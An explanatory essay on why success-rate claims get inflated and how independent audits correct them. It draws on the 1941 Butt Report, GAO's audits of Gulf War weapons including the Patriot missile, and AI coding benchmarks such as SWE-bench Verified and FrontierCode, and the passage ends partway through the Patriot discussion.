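# Why demonstrated capability claims get inflated and how independent audits correct them

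## What a capability claim consists of and what an audit does

A capability claim is a statement that a system achieves a stated result at a stated rate, made to persuade a buyer, a funder, a legislator or the public. Weapons makers and armed services have long issued such claims, and AI developers now issue them with almost every new model. These claims tend to be inflated. When outsiders have rechecked the records, they have often found a much lower rate, as they did for the Patriot missile after the 1991 Gulf War. An audit is an examination of a claim and its underlying records by someone who did not make the claim and does not gain from it.

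The weapons cases are older and better documented than the AI ones, and the same method applies to both. In one of the clearest cases, a British civil servant checked in the first half of August 1941 whether the Royal Air Force's night bombers were reaching their targets.

### The Butt Report

By 1941 RAF Bomber Command attacked Germany mainly at night, because its daytime losses had been prohibitive. In the dark, crews navigated mostly by dead reckoning, working out their position from speed, heading and elapsed time. After they returned, they reported where they had bombed. Mark Stout, in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, describes the initial debriefings as encouraging, and that optimism reached the Cabinet. Its weekly briefing for 17–24 July 1941, quoted in War History Online's *The Butt Report*, listed more than 670 tons of high explosive and estimated that "a large proportion" of the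 bombs had fallen in the target areas.

Planners relied on the same belief. According to *The Making of Bombing Strategy*, a chapter of the British official history, a directive of 9 July ordered bombers to attack railway targets in the Ruhr, a heavily defended industrial region, on moonlit nights. The planners assumed that ninety aircraft would attack the primary target each time, with an average aiming error of six hundred yards.

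Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the crews' reports. He had David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist in the War Cabinet secretariat, compare them with 633 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July on more than 500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Such photographs were hard to get. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) explains that the crew had to release a flash through the flare chute while the pilot held a level course at the most dangerous point of the flight, and that smoke, gunbursts and searchlights often spoiled the picture. But a legible photograph showed where the aircraft had been, whatever the crew believed. Butt then checked whether each aircraft had been within five miles of its target, which was a lenient test. The results for aircraft whose crews had reported an attack were as follows:

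| Attacks counted | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | one in three |
| French ports | two in three |
| Germany as a whole | one in four |
| The Ruhr | one in ten |
| Nights with a full moon | two in five |
| Nights without a moon | one in fifteen |

Every figure in the table excludes aircraft that reported no attack, because they turned back, broke down or could not find the target. In his summary, Butt wrote only that the share of all sorties was "less than one-third". According to the official history, counting every aircraft sent out lowers the proportions by another third. That reduces one-third to two-ninths, or about 22 percent.

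Later writers have given several other numbers, mostly because they mix up which aircraft they are counting. *Bomber Command in Crisis* gives one in five for all aircraft sent, which fits Butt's findings. War History Online wrongly applies the same figure to the bombers that reported success. The RAF's *Operational Research in the R.A.F* reports that about a quarter of the bombers claiming an attack had made one, which is Butt's figure for Germany, without the easier French ports. A figure of 5 percent of all aircraft sent also circulates, but it is too low. It would be right only if about 15 percent of the bombers sent had reported an attack, and the official history's correction implies that roughly two-thirds did. With the same correction, Butt's numbers come near 5 percent only in the hardest cases, at about 7 percent for the Ruhr and about 4 percent for moonless nights.

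### The parts of a success rate

The same set of photographs can therefore give a success rate anywhere from two in three to about one in twenty-two without anyone falsifying anything. A success rate has five parts, each of which can raise it: the attempts it covers, the rule for scoring them, the evidence for each success, the conditions, and the choice of which results to report.

A rate's denominator is the set of attempts over which it is calculated. An officer who wants to know how well crews bomb once they have found a target may reasonably leave out those who turned back, but a planner deciding how many bombers to build has to include them, since the country pays for every aircraft. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, used the larger denominator in October 1940, when he estimated that one in three of the aircraft he despatched on shorter flights attacked the primary target,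 and only one in five on longer ones. His estimate is close to what Butt found ten months later, and it fits poorly with the confident planning of July 1941.

A scoring rule decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Butt's rule was generous to the bombers because it allowed them a radius of five miles (8,800 yards). That is nearly fifteen times the aiming error that the July directive assumed, and a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles. Butt pointed out that around any town but Berlin most of this area would be open country, so the share of aircraft hitting built-up areas "must be very much less". A reader who takes "one in three" to mean that one in three bombers hit something inflates the figure by an amount that nobody measured.

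A capability claim also needs evidence. Before the photographs, the main evidence for a success was the word of the crew, and a crew could be sincere and wrong. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, from the Canadian official history, describes a raid on Mannheim in May 1942 after which many crews were quite sure that they had reached the town and bombed it. Some had recognised the river. The night photographs showed that almost the whole force had bombed forest fires, and possibly decoys. Both sides made such errors. In an air battle near Heligoland in December 1939, German fighters engaged twenty-two British bombers, of which ten got home. The German pilots believed that they had shot down thirty-four, and the British overestimated the German losses at least threefold. A corroborated success is one with a record independent of the operator's own report, and in 1941 Bomber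 Command had few. It owned thirteen night cameras in December 1940 and seventy-five the following March.

Conditions affected the result as much as anything the crews did. Butt's proportion was six times higher under a full moon than with no moon. An average over two months therefore reflects a particular mix of moonlight, haze, gunfire and distance. A force that flew more often to French ports would have scored better without having improved.

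Selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable results from a larger set, can also inflate a capability claim. A spokesman in 1941 could have announced that two-thirds of attacking bombers reached the target area, which was true for the French ports. The selection need not be deliberate. According to *Bomber Command in Crisis*, Bomber Command had examined photographs in April and June and found the crews' reports over-optimistic both times. The Cabinet still read in July that a large proportion of the bombs were falling in the target areas.

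A published score for an AI model has the same parts. The attempts are the tasks and the number of tries the model had at each. The scoring rule may be a set of software tests, a human grader, or another model's verdict. The evidence is the log of what the model did, if outsiders may read it. The testers set the conditions by deciding how much time and which tools to allow, and the developer chooses which scores to announce.

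### Demonstration, operational test and audit

On 21 July 1941, while Butt's two months of photographs were still accumulating, Churchill and his colleague Clement Attlee went to see the new heavy bombers. Five four-engined aircraft flew past at low altitude, and the party particularly liked the Lancaster. The flypast was a demonstration, which shows a system under conditions chosen by the people who built it or want it bought. It established that the aircraft existed and could fly, but it gave no evidence of whether a tired navigator could find Essen in haze. It may well have left the visitors feeling better about the bombing campaign.

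An operational test puts the system in the hands of typical users, under conditions close to those of real use. The RAF reached this kind of test in stages with Gee, a radio navigation aid that entered service in March 1942. In early trials over the Isle of Man, the best crews of one bomber group dropped flares on Gee readings. These trials could show what the device did in skilled hands, but they were a poor guide to how the whole force would perform with it. According to the RAF history, the scientists attached to Bomber Command normally followed the service trials of a new aid by analysing what the average crew achieved in training, and then measured performance on actual raids. In April 1942 sixty-nine aircraft went to Cologne with orders to bomb on their Gee fix alone, and some of the bombs landed as far as ten miles away. Gee did help crews get near a target, and operational research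 that spring suggested that it was doubling the number of aircraft that arrived over the target area.

Unlike both, an audit need not involve a test. Butt did no flying himself, but took an existing claim and worked out what the records underneath it could support. His position qualified him to do this, because he belonged to neither the Air Ministry nor Bomber Command and his career did not depend on the bombers' success. Cherwell, who commissioned the work, was one of the main advocates of bombing within a year, which makes it hard to dismiss the inquiry as a hostile exercise.

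Four kinds of organisation recur in the later American cases. The programme office manages a weapon's development and purchase for the military, and so has a stake in its success. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's internal but independent weapons-testing authority. GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004 and the Government Accountability Office since, is the audit agency of the US Congress. The Congressional Research Service, a branch of the Library of Congress, writes analyses for members of Congress, largely from evidence that others have gathered.

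The roles in AI match these only roughly. A developer, the company that trains and sells a model, acts as both manufacturer and programme office, and usually runs the first tests as well. Benchmark makers write fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, for comparing models, but often do not supervise the testing. Outside evaluators test models or review a developer's evidence. They come closest to auditors when they can see the records and do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

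### How the Air Staff answered, and what changed

The RAF's commanders did not accept Butt's figures. Peirse wrote on his copy that at such a rate Bomber Command could not have done the damage it was known to have done. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded a bomber group, objected that the lack of a photograph of the target did not prove that a crew had missed it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, the senior staff officer at Bomber Command, said that the weather had been unusually bad, that a tenth of the sorties was too small a sample, and that squadron commanders tended to give the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, added that inexperienced navigators had probably taken their pictures too long after releasing the bombs. He also pointed out that only 24 percent of the German bombers tracked over Britain had reached their target area.

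Some of these objections were sound. Nearly half the photographs did not coincide with the bombing, as Butt himself had said. He kept them because they still allowed a comparison between where the aircraft was and where its navigator had calculated it to be, which is a reasonable use for a question about navigation. The complaint about sample size has less force. With 500 sorties chosen at random, a proportion of one in three has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true margin is wider because crews on the same raid shared the same weather, but not nearly wide enough to rescue the claim. Saundby's point about the cameras could have mattered more, since a larger sample does not remove bias. But Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later said that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their *best* crews. Peirse's argument relied on damage estimates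 that were themselves in doubt, since reconnaissance had already found oil plants undamaged and working after Bomber Command claimed to have knocked them out. Portal's German comparison, if anything, makes Butt's result more believable.

A second count settled the matter. Bomber Command, which had disputed Butt's findings, set up its own Operational Research Section in September 1941 at Peirse's request. The section's scientists reviewed the three months after the Butt Report and found that only 15 percent of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target, which was worse than Butt's result on either denominator.

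By then the exact figure no longer mattered much. Cherwell told Churchill that "however inaccurate the figures may be", they were striking enough to show how badly navigation needed improving. Portal thought they might be "wide of the mark" but agreed with Cherwell. Navigation became the first priority in night bombing, ahead of bomb-aiming. The official history calls Butt's service to Bomber Command "second to none".

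The finding also helped to change what the bombers were for. If crews could not get within five miles of a railway yard, the air force could stop sending them or send many of them elsewhere. Sir Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the Air Staff, and the physicist Patrick Blackett both wanted it to do much more against German submarines. The Air Staff instead chose targets large enough to hit. The directive of July 1941 had already assigned whole towns as targets for moonless nights, and a new one in February 1942 made civilian morale the primary object. Mr Justice Singleton, a judge who reviewed the use of the bomber force that year, even treated its inaccuracy as a reason to leave the policy alone, because ordering bombers to attack submarine factories they could not hit would achieve nothing.

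The capability claim that burning towns would break German morale or halt production was new. Butt's photographs provided no evidence about it, and the evidence for it was thin. According to the Government of Canada history, air raids on Hull and Birmingham had reduced production in those cities by no more than 5 percent, and closer study of the British towns Cherwell cited as examples had found no panic. Portal and Harris kept to the policy. Harris wanted another demonstration to win over the doubters, and he decided to send a thousand bombers over one city in one night.

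## Checking what the number measures and which attempts it counts

Fifty years after the Butt Report, American auditors checked the claims made about an entire air war. Operation Desert Storm, the campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 43 days. Television audiences saw videos of laser-guided bombs travelling down ventilator shafts, and the Pentagon and the manufacturers later published similarly impressive success rates. Funding depended on these rates, since in 1993 the Pentagon cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf as a reason for its plans to buy more advanced weapons.

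Two members of Congress asked GAO whether the claims were true. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the unclassified version of a 1996 report, compares them with strike records, damage assessments and interviews with more than 100 pilots. Many of the claims were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable". Few of them contained bad arithmetic. More often, the number was a reasonable measure of something other than what readers assumed. Auditors therefore start by writing the rate as a fraction and stating what the numerator and denominator count.

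### Rates that answer a different question

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. After the war, the Pentagon told Congress that its "launching system success rate was 98 percent". GAO traced the missiles stage by stage and found that crews had loaded a mission into a missile 307 times. Nineteen of these attempts had problems before launch, ten of them only temporary, which left 288 launches. Six missiles failed while their boosters were firing, and 282 reached cruising flight. The Pentagon presumably got 98 percent by dividing 282 by 288. Dividing by all 307 attempts gives 92 percent. Both rates measure only whether a missile reached cruising flight, not whether it hit its target.

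In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent of Tomahawks had hit their targets. The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later calculated the hit rate, but censors deleted it from the public version of GAO's report. They left in a statement that, among the 230 missiles whose results the analysts could assess, about as many failed to arrive as hit their targets. Since others arrived and missed, the hit rate cannot have been much above 50 percent. Even the later count was generous, because it treated a missile that landed in the dirt as a hit if its fragments did minor damage to the aimpoint.

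Texas Instruments advertised its Paveway III guidance system for laser-guided bombs with the slogan "one target, one bomb", and Pentagon officials took up the phrase. GAO picked 20 targets that each had a single aimpoint, among them bridges, bunkers and aircraft shelters, and counted the Paveway III bombs dropped on each. The number ranged from two to ten and averaged four.

A selected sample of 20 cannot give a reliable average for the war, but it is enough to disprove a slogan that allows no exceptions. However, the slogan is about how many bombs a target needs, and GAO counted how many the aircraft dropped. At Tallil airfield, at least seven bombs hit one bunker, although the aircraft's video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. Nobody had passed this on before the next aircraft took off. The average number needed was therefore probably below four. Many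 of these targets still needed more than one, as the Pentagon itself told GAO, because a hardened shelter can survive a direct hit. GAO also accepted that destroying a small target took clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones.

GAO compared the manufacturers' statements with its own findings. Four of the statements show how a claim can be literally defensible, or at least hard to refute, and still mislead a buyer.

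| Manufacturer and product | Statement | GAO's finding |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics, F-16 fighter | It works "no matter what the weather, day or night" | Cloud, haze, smoke and dust impaired its guided weapons and sometimes ruled them out. In bad weather pilots had only less accurate unguided bombs |
| McDonnell Douglas, Tomahawk missile | Crews can launch it "in any weather" | Weather limits the missile mainly in the target area, not at the launch point |
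| Lockheed, F-117 stealth aircraft | Thirty aircraft struck 37 high-value targets during the first night | The unit's own records show hits on 21 of the 37 |
| Texas Instruments, Paveway guidance | Paveway accounted for nearly 50 percent of the targets destroyed | Nobody had collected data that could show which munition destroyed what share of the targets |

### The F-117's 80 percent

The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, was designed to be hard for radar to detect. It flew only at night and carried at most two laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon reported to Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs in the Gulf War and that 1,634 of them had hit, a rate of 80 percent. Other official counts put the hits between 1,659 and 1,669, and the database of the 37th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew the aircraft, had 1,677. But an Air Force history that counted 1,669 hits gave the rate as 75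 percent, which implies about 2,225 attempts. The counts therefore differed more on the number of attempts than on the number of hits.

GAO went through the wing's database and looked for hits that lacked video evidence or conflicted with something else in the record.

| Reason to doubt a recorded hit | Hits | Share of 1,677 |
|---|---|---|
| The database also gives a distance by which the bomb missed | 360 | 21.5% |
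| No video of the mission | 96 | 5.7% |
| Faulty video, or video that does not show the impact | 69 | 4.1% |
| Analysts' remarks contradict the hit ("Dud wpn", "Hit on wrong bunker") | 49 | 2.9% |
| At least one of these reasons | 535 | 31.9% |

The first four rows add up to 574, which counts some hits more than once because they had more than one problem. The remaining 1,142 hits, or 68 percent, had video to support them and nothing against them. The hit rate stays at 80 percent if every doubtful hit was sound. If they were all misses, it falls to 68 percent of that, which GAO rounded to 55 percent.

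All of these figures concern bombs that left the aircraft, and many never did. The Air Force planned 2,271 strikes, each of which meant sending one F-117 to put one or more bombs on a particular aimpoint. In 569 cases the pilot dropped nothing. Bad weather accounted for 412 of these, and other aborts in the air or on the ground for 157. Iraqi defences accounted for none. That leaves 1,702 strikes with bombs dropped, or 75 percent of those planned. The whole calculation is short:

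- Claimed hit rate per bomb dropped: 1,634 ÷ 2,040 = 80 percent
- Lowest hit rate per bomb dropped: 80 percent × 68 percent = about 55 percent
- Share of planned strikes that released bombs: 1,702 ÷ 2,271 = 75 percent
- Hit rate for a planned strike: 75 percent × 55 percent = 41 percent at the lowest, and 75 percent × 80 percent = 60 percent at the highest

The last line mixes strikes and bombs. The 1,702 strikes released about 2,040 bombs, or 1.2 each, so the chance that at least one bomb from a strike hit was a little higher than GAO's range suggests.

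A planner has to count the aborted strikes, as with the British bombers that turned back in 1941. Weather aborts also partly reflected the F-117's own limitations, because cloud stopped the pilot from finding the target and blocked the laser that guided the bomb. GAO put the combined rate of cancelled and aborted flights for all Air Force aircraft in the war at about 8 percent, although that average covers many kinds of mission. It also pointed out that low cloud is much rarer over Baghdad than over Korea, where the same aircraft might have had to fight next.

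The hit rate depended on a scoring rule that the wing had changed. In peacetime training, a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aimpoint was a "gross error", and a bomb without video was a miss. During the war, officers counted a hit whenever they judged that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. A bomb that missed the intended bunker in an ammunition depot but struck the one next door counted as a hit. A former intelligence officer of the wing defended the change by saying that a bomb landing four feet from a radar would do its job. He was surely right, and a commander deciding whether to send another aircraft needs something like the wartime rule. But the Air Force described a stricter rule to the public. Its 1991 account of the war stated that pilots aimed for a particular corner, vent or door, and that a bomb which hit the building but not that spot counted as a miss. Readers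 of that account would have taken the 80 percent hit rate to mean much greater accuracy than the wing had recorded.

How far the rate should fall depends mostly on the 360 hits with a recorded miss distance. Half of these bombs landed within five metres of the aimpoint, and the average distance was 13 metres, against 69 metres for the bombs that the wing itself recorded as misses. Most of the 360 therefore probably did the damage their pilots intended, although some look implausible as hits, since the largest distance was 164.5 metres. A rough middle estimate from GAO's figures would keep the hits whose only problem is a recorded miss distance and reject the 175 to 214 with any other problem, the exact number depending on how much the problems overlap. That gives a hit rate of 70 to 72 percent of bombs dropped, or 52 to 54 percent of planned strikes. GAO did not offer a middle figure. It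 tried checking a sample of the videos, but gave up on a bomb-by-bomb recount because crews had reused some tapes during the war and others were missing, mislabelled or unreadable.

The 96 hits without video affect the hit rate less, but counting them is a worse problem in principle. The wing credited them on the pilots' word, citing the superior accuracy the F-117 had shown in the war. This reasoning is circular, because those hits were part of the evidence for that accuracy. Air Force analysts were more sceptical of other pilots' claims. They credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three claimed, and F-111F pilots with half of the tanks they claimed without other evidence. Halving the F-117's 96 hits in the same way would lower its hit rate by just over two percentage points.

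In its written comment, the Pentagon agreed with GAO's main finding, which it said "corrects exaggerated information" in the report to Congress. It defended the F-117 by adding that what mattered was that "two out of every five bombs delivered were on target". This understates the aircraft's accuracy because it uses the wrong denominator. Two in five is the lowest estimate for planned strikes, while the lowest estimate for bombs delivered is 55 percent.

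GAO called the F-117's rate of 41 to 60 percent "highly effective" and thought the F-117 might well have been the most accurate aircraft of the war, though the data could not prove it. A Pentagon official quoted in The Spokesman-Review nevertheless dismissed GAO's analysis as simplistic.

The attacks on the opening night yield several hit rates. The Air Force planned to drop 27 bombs from F-117s on 15 targets belonging to the Iraqi air defence system. The pilots dropped 22 bombs and recorded 17 hits, of which ten had no problem in the record. The hit rate could therefore be truthfully reported as 77 percent (17 of 22), 63 percent (17 of 27), 45 percent (10 of 22) or 37 percent (10 of 27). None of these rates measures whether the targets stopped working. Intelligence analysts assessed 11 of the 15 targets and judged two damaged enough to need no further attack. That fraction, two out of 11,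 is the most relevant to Lockheed's claim that the night's strikes had "collapsed" the air defences.

A speaker can also leave out attempts by choosing when to stop counting. An Air Force general told Congress that F-117s had destroyed three of the four reactors at the Baghdad nuclear research centre in one night, day six of the campaign, after a large raid by F-16s had failed. GAO found that the Air Force sent another 48 F-117s to the site on seven later nights, the last on day 38, and that they dropped 66 more bombs. The general's comparison counted only one F-117 attack and left out most of the effort the target took.

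### Tasks that drop out of an AI score

The same questions apply to coding benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified was for a time the one that AI developers cited most. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of an issue, such as a bug, and has to write a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue. Automated tests then check whether the patch works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 older problems. It has since stopped using the benchmark, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives its reasons.

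In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported a score of 54.6 percent for the new model. The score covers only 477 of the 500 problems, because the other 23 would not run on OpenAI's computers. GPT‑4.1 solved about 260 of the 477. If the 23 count as failures, its score drops to 52.1 percent. OpenAI also printed this lower figure and listed the 23 problems by name, so anyone can repeat the calculation. If GPT‑4.1 had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7 percent, a figure OpenAI did not print.

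These omissions are easier to excuse than the F-117's aborted strikes, because cloud over a target is a normal part of bombing, while a test that crashes on a developer's computer reveals little about the model. The missing problems are best treated as unmeasured, so the result should be given as a range of about five points. That range is too small to affect a claim that a model can solve around half of the problems, but it matters a good deal when two developers' scores are three points apart and they have left out different problems.

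Leaving out problems was common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI also used 477 problems for GPT-5, and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before fixing the faults and moving to all 500 in later releases. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16. The possible effect grows with the score. A model that solves 90 percent of 477 problems might solve only 86 percent of 500, a difference of four points, compared with two and a half for GPT-4.1.

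In the same announcement, OpenAI reported benchmark results that depended on the grader. MultiChallenge tests how well a model follows instructions over a long conversation, and another AI model grades the answers. With the standard grader, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent, 10.5 points above its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI noticed that this grader often made mistakes and tried a stronger one. GPT-4.1's score rose to 46.2 percent, but GPT-4o's rose more, to 39.9 percent, which cut the lead to 6.3 points. OpenAI used the standard grader for its headline result to be consistent with the public leaderboard, so the headline understated GPT-4.1's score and probably overstated its improvement. Both sets of results are in the appendix.

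### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A patch that passes the automated tests has met a real requirement, but not the last one. In an open-source project, a programmer submits a change as a pull request (PR), and the maintainers, who look after the project, either merge it into the shared code or send it back.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured the gap between passing the benchmark's automated tests and being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR collected solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of the AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They decided whether they would merge each patch and gave a reason if they would not. Patches that had failed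 the automated tests counted as rejected.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. A model could hardly be expected to do better, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores with this correction and 35 points below without it. Even with the correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

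Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the issue, which is more serious for a benchmark that had marked them correct. Even when METR used a looser standard, whether the patch was at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, the scores were about half of the test scores.

This is good evidence that a test score of 60 percent did not mean that a model could finish 60 percent of a project's issues unaided. It is weaker evidence about what the models could have done, because they had one attempt and no feedback. A human programmer normally revises a patch after review, and METR thought that better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The review was also artificial in ways that could have hurt or helped the AI patches. The maintainers had no automated checks to help them, but METR told them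 to overlook missing tests, which favoured the patches. METR found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when it counted only the leading models. All five models are now old, and the gap may be quite different for current ones.

A benchmark can instead make mergeability the scoring rule. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this in June 2026 with FrontierCode. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and divided the grading criteria into two groups (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). "Blockers" are criteria that a solution must meet to be merged, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that meets them all earns a weighted share of the remaining points, for things like readability. The score is therefore not the percentage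 of tasks that a model completed. The pass rate is always at least as high as the score, because a passing solution can earn less than full marks and a failing one earns nothing.

Mergeability can be too strict a standard for some purposes. In one published example, the task was to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was identical, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, splitting the message. A maintainer has good reason to care about this, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs a script to work once.

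The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. If every task has equal weight, it must have scored about 87 percent on the easiest 50. Lu and colleagues published the first three figures together and led with the lowest. A vendor could have led with a much higher figure and been just as accurate.

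In October Cognition replaced the benchmark with a stricter version. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the new version and its predecessor, 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 to 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3 to 42.8, and SWE-2 from 50.0 to 23.9, which moved it from third place to last. The gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. None of the models had become less capable. Cognition had raised its standards for merging, but it had also chosen larger tasks, whose model solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average, so the drop does not measure the effect of the stricter standards alone.

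### One try and the best of several

Gulf War hit rates, like AI scores, can mislead when they don't account for the number of attempts. GAO compared the F-117 with an older, non-stealthy bomber, the F-111F, on 49 targets that both had attacked with guided bombs. The F-111F's crews reported hitting the target in 85 percent of their strikes, and the F-117's pilots in 80 percent. But the F-111F dropped an average of 2.1 bombs per strike, and a strike counted as a hit if at least one bomb struck the target. The F-117 averaged only 1.1. If each aircraft's bombs all had the same independent chance of hitting, the F-117 was more accurate per bomb, at about 75 percent compared with a little under 60 percent for the F-111F. GAO could not tell whether the extra bombs explained the F-111F's higher reported rate, because its unit had not recorded how many bombs hit.

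AI models give different answers to the same problem on different tries, so a tester can let them try several times. Researchers write *pass@1* for the share of problems a model solves in one try, and *pass@5* for the share it solves at least once in five. If the chance of success on each try is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 40 percent chance of solving each problem in one try has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, chance of solving it at least once in five.

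Real problems differ in difficulty, which changes the result a lot. Suppose a second model solves half the problems 80 percent of the time and never solves the others. Its single-try score is also 40 percent.

| Measure | 40% chance on every problem | 80% on half the problems, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in a single try | 40% | 40% |
| Solved at least once in five tries | 92% | 50% |
| Solved in all five tries | 1% | 16% |

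The first model looks far better if one success is enough, and the second looks better if the user needs the same result every time. The single-try score does not distinguish them. A reader who sees only "92 percent" cannot calculate the 40 percent either, because that depends on how the failures are distributed across the problems.

Counting the best of several tries is fair when the user can easily recognise a good answer, as with a mathematical proof that software can check. It is misleading when the tester uses the benchmark's hidden tests to find the one success among, say, five software patches, because a user would have to choose between the patches without those tests. Averaging several runs, by contrast, still gives a single-try score, but with less noise, as when OpenAI averaged five runs of GPT-4.1 on one benchmark of customer-service tasks.

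Lu and colleagues combined the two methods. They ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the level with the best average. Choosing the best level is mostly reasonable, because customers can choose it too. But it slightly overstates a model's performance, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to include some luck, and a model with more levels has more chances of a lucky average.

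### Questions for a headline rate

A reader can put the following questions to a published rate before looking at any of the evidence behind it.

1. What has to happen for an attempt to count as a success, and would the person who needs the result agree that it was one?
2. What does the denominator count, in words? If some attempts dropped out, what is the rate when all of them count as failures, and what is it when all of them count as successes?
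3. Is the scoring rule the one that the publisher describes in public, and did anyone change it along the way?
4. Is the figure a share of whole successes, or does it include partial credit?
5. How many tries did the system have at each task, and who or what chose the try that counted?
6. If the claim compares two systems, do both rates use the same attempts, the same rule and the same number of tries?

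## Checking the evidence behind each counted success

During the Gulf War, the US Army credited its Patriot missiles with destroying every Iraqi Scud they had engaged. Over the next fourteen months, the Army lowered the figure several times, and in September 1992 GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about one engagement in eleven. Videotape supported most of the F-117's claimed hits, but Patriot batteries kept almost no record of what happened to a Scud after a missile exploded near it. The Army therefore inferred most of its Patriot successes from a computer signal, the absence of reported damage, or telephone calls.

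Raytheon designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the Army adapted it in the late 1980s to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three missiles of the newest version. A Patriot flew up the Scud's path almost head-on and exploded when its fuse sensed the target, throwing out about 900 metal pellets of 50 grams each, so it did not have to hit the Scud itself. The Iraqis had made interception harder, apparently by accident. To double the Scud's range, they lightened the warhead and lengthened the fuel tanks, and the modified missile usually broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere. The warhead then fell at several times the speed of sound with a stream of wreckage behind it.

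The Army counted an engagement whenever a battery fired one or more Patriots at a Scud, whatever the result. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) put the number of engagements at about 44, with about 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The Army at first counted 47, and the exact figures are still secret.

### How the success rate fell

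General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, told reporters on 30 January 1991 that Patriot's success rate was 100 percent, with 33 Scuds engaged and 33 destroyed. Four days earlier, a briefer from his own command had reported that Patriots had intercepted 18 Scuds over Saudi Arabia but completely destroyed only 16. One surviving warhead had exploded in Riyadh and killed a civilian. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service report, collected these statements and many later ones.

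| Date | Claim or finding | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Schwarzkopf: 33 of 33 Scuds destroyed | 100% |
| February 1991 | President Bush: 41 of 42 intercepted | 98% |
| March 1991 | Army: 45 of 47 intercepted | 96% |
| December 1991 to February 1992 | Army: over 80% successful in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | about 70% |
| April 1992 | Army: over 70% successful in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel | 59% |
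| April 1992 | Army: warhead destroyed | 52% |
| April 1992 | Army: warhead destroyed, with high confidence | 25% |
| September 1992 | GAO: strong evidence that the warhead was destroyed | 9% |

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* gives a series of success rates (100, 96, 80, 70, 52, 25 and 9 percent) that do not all count the same thing. The 80 percent matches the Army's early figure for Saudi Arabia alone, while 70 percent was both its early figure for Saudi Arabia and Israel together and its later figure for Saudi Arabia. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army counted an intercept when a Patriot's fuse went off within lethal range of a Scud. Bush told Raytheon's workers, moments after giving them the figure of 41 out of 42, that not every intercept destroyed its target completely.

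The Army's figures for April 1992 are at least consistent with each other. Seven successes in 17 engagements over Israel and 19 in 27 over Saudi Arabia would give 41 and 70 percent, and together they make 26 out of 44, or 59 percent. All these rates exclude the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran on 25 February 1991, because the battery there never fired and there was no engagement to score. It had failed to track the missile because of a software fault.

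### The "probable kill" signal

A Patriot battery's computer displayed a "probable kill" when a missile detonated near the target's calculated position. If the missile failed to find a target, it destroyed itself after a set delay and the computer recorded a miss. The "probable kill" signal helped crews decide whether to fire again, but it showed only that the missile had detonated at about the right time and place, which could happen in several ways without damaging a warhead.

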